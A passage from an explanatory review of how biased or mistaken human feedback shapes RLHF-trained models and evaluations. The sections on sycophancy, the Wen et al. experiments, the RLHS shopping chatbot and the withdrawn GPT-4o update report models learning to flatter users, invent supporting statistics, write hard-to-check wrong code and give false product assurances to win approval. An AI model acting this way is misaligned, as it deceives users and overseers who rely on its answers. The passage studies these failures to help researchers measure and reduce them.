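If the starting model almost never agrees with a mistake, p is near zero and optimisation has little agreement to amplify. When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeable answers have a higher average reward than the others, and falls if they have a lower one. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, so a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can make agreement rise even when agreeable answers have the lower average reward.

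The type of answer that wins more votes does not always earn the higher average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correction 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, yet it earns a lower average reward because the fitted reward gap in the tenth pair outweighs the gaps in the other nine combined.

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

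The researchers then used best-of-N sampling with ordinary answers from another model. As N rose, sycophancy increased on questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. Preference training therefore doesn't always make models more sycophantic, but in this test the reward gap predicted where sycophancy would increase.

The experiment measured reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might reward agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the problem should be worst when the person who writes a question also judges the answers, but the researchers did not test this.

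### Reward models that lean further than people

A reward model can also exaggerate a bias in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For 100 questions per feature, three people compared the two versions of each answer. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

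The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%. For the reward models, the rate was only about 15% for list formatting, but above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who labelled the data chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers with jargon may have had better content, which would teach a reward model to value jargon even if people dislike it on its own.

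This study uses the majority human judgment as its standard of comparison, but the majority can be wrong. On a pair that misleads most people, a reward model whose choice differs from theirs may be right.

### Why accuracy checks can miss bad labels

Asking judges to explain their choices can fail to catch wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one the person had chosen, and asked why it was better. People failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

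The other answer was no longer on the screen, so people had to rely on memory. The result suggests that a judge's explanation is poor evidence that the recorded choice is the one they made. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, or that different people erred in the same direction.

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped labels in a public collection of about 160,000 comparisons and trained two sizes of reward model on them. Flipping 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu flipped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it barely changes as the gap shrinks. The formula for random flips predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for close pairs and at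 about 20% for pairs with a true gap of 2.

Flipping particular labels did more harm than flipping the same number at random:

| Labels flipped for the smaller model | Test pairs on which its preference changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest reward gaps | 23% |
| The 30% with the smallest reward gaps | 40% |

People are most likely to disagree or hesitate over close pairs, so errors there are plausible. A developer could be badly mistaken in assuming that 30% wrong labels will do as little harm as 30% random flips.

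When half the labels were flipped at random, picking the answer the corrupted reward model scored highest, out of up to 64, was no better than picking one at random, even though the highest score kept rising with the number of answers. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels, so the test compares the corrupted models with the original labels rather than with the truth.

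### Small shifts with a shared cause

Judges' circumstances might also bias them in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material under strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They give a calculation and a plan for testing the idea, but no measurements from preference data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is related work.

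In one calculation, a fifth of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating answer. This moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. At an optimisation strength of k = 10, that advantage would raise the validating answer's share from 50% to about 77%. Recruiting more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

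### Known biases and unknown ones

To correct a bias, a developer has to decide what counts as one. In the earlier example, judges choose as if a confident tone were worth 1.5. The tone may be worth nothing, in which case the judges are biased by 1.5, or they may be unbiased and right to value it at 1.5 because confident answers are clearer. Both explanations predict the same votes.

Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any feature. If every judge's bias towards the feature rises by some amount and the feature's true value falls by the same amount, no vote becomes more or less likely. Researchers can therefore use votes to work out how much more one judge favours a feature than another does, if enough of the judges have compared the same pairs, but not how much bias all the judges share.

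The researchers correct for the bias by having the developer name the feature that judges favour. Their version of DPO adds a term for how much judges favour it, which absorbs the shared bias that the trained model would otherwise learn. In the experiment with names, this removed 81–95% of the shift. When the researchers named only one of the two features, gender or race, the bias on the other remained. A method designed for disagreement between groups of judges removed only 4–18% of the shift, because a shared bias causes no disagreement.

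With real judges, who favoured longer answers, ordinary training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385. With the correction, they averaged between 335 and 341 tokens. That may not be the right length, since longer answers are sometimes better. By default, the method uses the starting model's behaviour as its reference point, including any bias that model already has. A developer who wants a different target has to choose it.

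The problem also arises outside this kind of training. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine what someone wants and how they fall short of it. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, so separating the two requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

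Experiments can sometimes help where observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines. Someone who overlooks half of their wins on machines that pay out 60% of the time behaves just like an unbiased person whose machines pay out 30% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two apart, even after watching for a long time.

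Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. If the observer makes the person's favourite machine fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, while a sufficiently biased one will explain the failures away and keep playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer wants, if the person starts out confident enough. The test does not work for the person who overlooks wins, because a run of failures contains no wins to overlook.

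### Correcting judges' beliefs

Some misleading preferences come from a false belief about the AI system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a judge who compares two routes for a self-driving car. The shorter route, which runs along a cliff, is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns from the judge's preference to take it could go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

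The researchers model a judge's choice as depending on how well the judge expects the system to act afterwards. They give an upper bound on how much a mistaken belief can reduce performance, based on how far that belief is from the ideal one. In a human study, they also found that priming people about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

Developers could therefore improve some labels by telling judges accurately what a system can do, but they would need to know this themselves, often before training has finished. This information also would not help with a judge who understands the system but likes confident prose.

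### Giving suspect labels less weight

Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model multiply the reward gap by a "rationality" parameter, β:

P = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

When β is low, the model treats choices as nearly random, so each label has less influence on the fitted reward. Developers usually use the same β for every label. Changing that shared value rescales all the rewards, but a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the right one if most judges prefer it.

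*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead sets β separately for each label. A model judge estimates the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β as that probability rises. If wrong labels outnumber right ones three to one, the right answer ranks higher only if β for the wrong labels is less than a third of β for the right ones.

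The researchers simulated labels in that three-to-one ratio for a large set of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. The language model they trained with separate values of β was right 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with one fixed value and 42.4% for the model before training.

The method gets its extra information from the model judge and from ground truth. Horter and colleagues used known answers to tune how sharply β falls. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the model judge had backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those. Training gained more than 80 points over the fixed-β version on all 21 biases that the model judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but at most one point on the four it detected with under 55% accuracy. A bias that the model judge shares with people would therefore probably remain.

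### Penalties and counterexamples

To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. The same calculation for the confident wrong answer gives a penalty of 0.5, which is enough to keep that answer's share at 30%. Removing all of the judges' bias would require a penalty of 1.5.

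The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and user error. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer includes only facts that support the user's view. If the detector misses implicit agreement, training may replace open agreement with it. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data. They took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. The new pairs taught reward models that an answer could have more of the feature and still be worse.

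This cut the average rate of conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering scores on a general test of reward models. The rate fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the change, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often than people did, so the counterexamples overcorrected them.

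A developer who adds counterexamples needs to know which feature to correct and how much that feature should count. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared part of a bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. Identifying those people would require either ground truth or an assumption about who is unbiased.

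## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

It can, especially when the model has no good way to find the right answer and the grader has no good way to check it. In the best-known experiment, people accepted many more wrong answers from models after training than before. But faults in the training set-up make the experiment weak evidence of how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

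### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what developers want. In this experiment, an answer key or a full set of tests determined it.
- The human rating is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training proxy is an automatic score that stands in for human ratings, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

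Training raises the proxy score. If the proxy shares people's weaknesses, as a reward model fitted to their biased choices does, human ratings can rise with the score while correctness stays the same.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In programming, it wrote code to solve a problem, and the code counted as correct only if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

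For question answering, one proxy was a reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. Another was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The rule's scores correlated with judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63).

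In the main study, 35 freelancers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers had already dismissed recruits who were careless or who simply agreed with the model.

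### What happened to the judges' accuracy

| Task and proxy | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

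Judges approved more answers in every setting, but correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare its wrong answers on the same questions.

Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. The judges also tried at least as hard as before. On question answering, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

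With a 58.5% error rate, judges were right only 41.5% of the time, which is below chance. If each of the 250 questions received one verdict, this is at most about 2.7 standard errors below 50%, so luck is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. The other two error rates were below 50%.

Judges' greater willingness to accept answers cannot fully explain the 58.5%. Accepting six more answers in every hundred could add at most six errors, but judges made about 16 more. If correctness did not change, they must have accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and about five fewer right ones. By the same arithmetic, judges in the other two settings accepted about eight and 14 more wrong answers in every hundred, and almost the same number of right ones as before.

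### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers badly. It cited irrelevant evidence, or began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

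The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on tests. These programs also had fewer of the common mistakes that judges looked for first.

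The researchers tried to detect the wrong programs in this experiment automatically, but their method did little better than guessing. They had adapted it from one that almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the proxies. On question answering, judges often said they were unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the model argued. On programming, their confidence became better calibrated. This comparison suggests that the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

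### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults when they inspected the experiment's code:

- The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before the model read it. GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened passages, judged that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained.
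- The reward models never saw the passage at all, so they could not check an argument against it.
- The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

On most questions, then, the model could only guess, and could earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already picked "B" 88.5% of the time.

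Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the other changes but left the passage text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This run therefore doesn't support their claim that the missing text entirely explains that pattern. The new model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

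A model can also become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same. Only human judges could have shown whether that happened in these runs, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings.

### The original authors' response

Wen and colleagues replied in the December 2025 version of the critique that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also pointed out that common training software shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed their models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for doing so.

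The last point is fair, since giving a model a reward it can exploit is different from training it to lie. But the original paper called its set-up a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention the shortened passages. Its appendix leaves the passage out of the listed inputs for both the reward model and the answering model, so a reader could not have worked out what each model was given.

The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because the judges in the study could look up at least part of an argument in the passage, whereas the reward model could not look anything up.

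### What survives the dispute

A fault in training does not invalidate the human measurements, because it does not change how people judged the resulting answers. The measurements show that a model's answers can become harder to judge without becoming more accurate, even when the judges are experienced and motivated. This finding applies to judges who had too little time to read the whole passage.

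The claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing is now weak for question answering. A developer would normally let a model read the text it is asked about, and in the corrected run, training mostly made the model more accurate.

The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of it. If the model trained on the full set of tests had the same limits, those limits can't explain why judges accepted fewer of its mistakes. But this setting isn't ordinary RLHF either, because it used a rule about two easy tests instead of a reward model fitted to human choices.

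The size of the effect is unknown. Chandna and colleagues think the reported figures are much too large, which is plausible for question answering, where the model had very little chance of being right. Researchers could get a better estimate by having people judge answers from the corrected run before and after training.

The faulty set-up does resemble one important case, where a model faces questions beyond its ability and nobody can check its answers properly. Sounding right is then easier for the model than being right, as in the earlier example of confident wrong answers.

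### A sales assistant that had the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found misleading answers even when the model had the information it needed. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied the feedback. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after each conversation, and another from ratings given after the simulated shopper found out whether the purchase met their needs.

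The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored each choice as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Average value of choice | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

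At the end of the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. But those who used the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, and their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their choices.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a chatbot's claims before and after training on immediate ratings. When the chatbot had information showing that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The chatbot's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it still mostly had the facts right but had stopped reporting them.

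These experiments avoid one fault in Wen and colleagues' set-up, because the chatbot could have told the truth. The grader still couldn't check whether it had. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves mathematically that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when judges see only part of what happens. But the training feedback in these experiments came from a simulated judge, and the human study compared two trained chatbots without testing the original one. The results also show that training made false claims more common, which is different from making each one more convincing.

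### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not test how much each change contributed.

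Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is good evidence that user approval can push a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want. But it doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' experiment, because OpenAI did not report whether the updated model gave more wrong answers or whether users believed them more often. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from training on paid annotators' ratings. Users judge conversations about their own lives and opinions, so they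 have more reason to reward agreement than annotators do.

### What users reward

Later studies suggest the incentive is still there. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI systems and flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings fell well below average if users' values or actions had been distorted, often because those users expressed regret, but stayed above average if their beliefs had been distorted. As with the shoppers, people can give bad advice a low rating once they discover it was bad, but they have no reason to while they still believe it.

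In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

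On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and about 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Training on such ratings would therefore favour the ordinary version over the more accurate one, but would do little to make a model more sycophantic than the ordinary version.

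The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so their results can't show that people preferred wrong answers to right ones.

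## What does a comparison with humans show when the humans are wrong?

When the humans are systematically wrong, a comparison with them often shows less than it appears to. Researchers use people in two ways when they test an AI system. In the first, people take the same test as the model, the researcher marks both against known answers, and the human score becomes the human baseline. Systematic error makes that baseline too easy to beat. In the second, people supply the answers themselves, as when a majority vote becomes the official label for an item. The model then loses marks for being right where people are wrong.

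### Beating people who score below chance

Gray and colleagues' untrained controls scored 42% on pairs of real and generated faces, so a detector that guessed would outperform them by eight points. A detector that scored 55% would outperform them by 13 points but would be less useful than their reversed choices, which would be right 58% of the time. By contrast, in a 2026 study, the models that outperformed young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits had to beat people who were right about 85% of the time.

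"Better than humans" therefore means little without the human score on the same items and the score expected from guessing. Two video benchmarks provide both.

*DF26* contains 271 real and 2,420 generated clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips from this collection and two older ones. The researchers also ran nine automatic detectors, all trained on older videos with manipulated faces.

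They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC is also the expected score for picking the fake from each such pair, so the signal detection formula can convert people's hit and false-alarm rates into a rough equivalent.

On the older collection CelebDF++, people's equivalent score is about 83%, and a detector called DFD-FCG scores 94%. On the new clips, people fall to about 71% and DFD-FCG to 50%. Whether this detector appears better than people therefore depends on which collection a researcher uses.

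The results also vary by generator. The table shows six of the ten generator settings for the detectors with the highest (GenD-PE) and lowest (Effort) average scores.

| Generator | Fakes that people called fake | People's expected score on pairs | GenD-PE | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 84% | 66.5% | 13.6% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 84% | 88.3% | 29.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 74% | 71.0% | 32.3% |
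| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 68% | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 42.7% | 64% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| LTX 2.3, from an image | 25.2% | 51% | 81.5% | 61.6% |

People called 24.0% of real clips fake, and 25.2% of LTX clips made from an image. They could not tell these LTX clips from real ones, but they did not call them real more often than the real clips. GenD-PE's 81.5% shows that the clips contain usable traces of their origin that people did not pick up.

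Effort did reverse real and fake on some generators. It scored 13.6% on about 200 clips from Grok Imagine, too many clips for luck to explain a score that low. Reversing its verdicts would raise that score to 86% but lower its score on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips to 31%. Detectors can therefore make systematic errors too, and, as with people, a correction that works on one kind of item can fail on another.

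People would score about 69% averaged over all ten settings, close to the 72.7% of the best detector, GenD-PE. The other eight detectors scored between 41% and 64%. The headline figure of 52.6% accuracy on fakes makes it easy to miss how close people came to the best detector.

The detectors scored low partly because of their training data. When the researchers retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo, its score on Grok Imagine rose from 66.5% to 96.8%, while its score on Kling barely changed. The comparison therefore applies to the people and detectors tested, not to human and machine ability in general.

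### A benchmark on which people do well

*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses close-up videos that people watch for the soothing sounds of actions such as cutting, tapping and brushing. Ten annotators, some of them video-generation researchers, judged equal numbers of real and generated clips, with sound where it was available. General-purpose models that can interpret video did the same task.

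| Judge | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 | Open-Sora 2 | Average over seven generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9% | 89.9% | 65.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.6% | 95.4% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.1% | 51.4% | 47.1% | 54.9% |

The human baseline here is demanding, and no model reached it on average. Several models scored 47–49% on some generators, but each of those scores comes from only about 200 clips, so they are consistent with guessing and don't show a reversal like Effort's.

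GPT-5 beat people on Sora 2 clips, but Sora 2 adds a visible watermark to its videos. When the researchers removed the watermarks, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 53.4%. A model can outscore even a good human baseline by using a clue that is absent outside the test.

### When people write the answer key

Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions and the researcher uses the human majority's answers as the key. The majority is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

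| Model | True accuracy | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Right on the 80, and on half of the 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Copies the majority | 80% | 100% |
| Right on 70 of the 80, and on all of the 20 | 90% | 70% |

The key ranks the perfect model below the one that copies human mistakes. It also puts 20 points between two models that are equally accurate. In general, if the majority is wrong on a share w of the questions and a model is right on a share b of those, then

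true accuracy − measured score = w(2b − 1)

The key underrates a model that gets more than half of the misleading questions right, and overrates one that gets fewer than half right.

Random errors in the answer key do less harm. If 20% of the answers were wrong at random, a perfect model would score 80%, a model with 90% accuracy about 74%, and one with 80% accuracy about 68%. As with randomly flipped preferences, the ranking would stay the same given enough questions. No model could score 100%, because random mistakes have no pattern to copy.

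Models could plausibly copy human errors when the same kind of people label both the training data and the test. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Such errors can change rankings, and the paper reports the proposed reason, which is that larger models reproduce the systematic label errors in their training data.

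*RePOPE* (2025) reports that some models, including versions of InternVL2.5, fell to the bottom of the ranking when researchers corrected the labels in a benchmark of questions about whether an object appears in a picture. But the corrected set no longer had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Whether the limit matters depends on how close models are to it. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right. Scoring much above that would mean agreeing with labellers' mistakes, but the best model scored 86.1%, so many of its errors were real. The estimate came from one listener who checked 197 clips and got three of them wrong.

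### Why a model judge can agree with people and still be wrong

Developers increasingly use model judges to grade answers, and usually validate these judges by measuring how often they agree with people. This method treats people's verdicts as correct, so when people are wrong, a model judge scores better by repeating their error than by giving the right verdict.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers rely on correlation with human judgment without agreeing on what human judgment is or how to collect it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that if people's answers depend on how a question is phrased, a model that matches those answers has only matched the effect of the phrasing. The paper recommends repeating the validation with different phrasings.

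In some studies, the model judge agrees with each person more than the two people agree with each other. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors independently graded programming assignments that a model also graded. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked an automatic grader's verdicts on answers to questions. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated on a five-point scale how far answers endorsed limits on human rights.

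| Study | Measure of agreement | Two people | Model and each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Unit Tests* | Kappa | 0.77 | 0.87 and 0.84 |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Same verdict | 85.8% | 86.6% and 87.9% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Same score | 56% | 80% and 62% |

These results do not establish that the model is the best judge of the three. *Beyond Unit Tests* says its result "does not establish superiority", because the 130 scores came from only five students and one run of the model. In the study of question answering, the gap is about two answers in 120. Among the answers chosen at random, neither person agreed noticeably more often with the automatic grader than with the other person.

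Larger samples would not show how often the verdicts are right either. Suppose each two-option item has a popular verdict, which each person independently gives 90% of the time and the model judge gives every time. Two people agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of items, and the model agrees with each of them on 90%. These percentages do not depend on how often the popular verdict is right.

| Popular verdict is right on | One person's accuracy | Model judge's accuracy | Agreement between people | Agreement with the model |
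|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of items | 86% | 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% of items | 58% | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 30% of items | 34% | 30% | 82% | 90% |

The model judge in this example gives the verdict a typical person would give, without the noise. It is therefore more accurate than people where the popular verdict is usually right, and less accurate where it is usually wrong.

The example also shows why agreement between people is not an upper limit for a model. *MKA* (2026) calls its raters' 99.8% agreement with each other the "ceiling" for an automatic rater, which reached 96.2%. Such high agreement shows that the raters applied the grading criteria consistently, but they could still all have missed the same flaw in the work.

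### What low agreement implies

When two people disagree about a two-option item with a correct answer, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on a share D of items, their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − D/2. The two people who checked the automatic grader disagreed on 17 of 120 answers, so their average accuracy was at most about 93%. Their agreement on the other 103 sets no lower limit on their accuracy, because they could have been wrong together.

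Low agreement between two people does not show which one is wrong, or that both are poor judges. Agreement of 82% could come from two people who are each right 90% of the time and err independently, or from one who is always right and one who is right 82% of the time. On matters of taste, disagreement might not reflect error.

A low kappa is even easier to misread, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether a model's legal analysis contained each required step. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14. Nearly all the analyses contained the steps, so people who always answered "yes" would also have agreed almost every time. Neither number measures how well they would have noticed a missing step.

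The correction for chance can be large for model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for all 21 models it tested. It also found that models that gave the same verdict when asked again often strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

Adding another model judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, found that its two model judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Their disagreements were still useful, because people disagreed about whether an answer was correct 8.4 times as often when the model judges disagreed as when they agreed.

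### Testing judges on planted errors

Deliberately created errors can reveal problems that agreement between a model and human raters hides. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three trained raters who scored recordings of customer-support calls from 1 to 5. On 152 ordinary calls, the model's score for audio clarity was within one point of the raters' average 93% of the time.

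The researchers then took high-quality recordings and added defects such as noise, silence and clipping, the harsh distortion heard when a signal is too loud. Clipping lowered the raters' average clarity score by at least a point on all eight recordings, but it didn't lower the model's clarity score by that much on any of them. The model instead gave lower scores for natural delivery on four of the eight, which the raters didn't do for any. This difference hadn't shown up when the model and the raters agreed on ordinary calls, because most of those calls were clear.

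Eight recordings per defect is a small sample, and only two of the 48 combinations of defect and score still showed a significant difference under the strictest test. But the method identifies specific weaknesses in both the model and the people, which an overall agreement figure cannot do.

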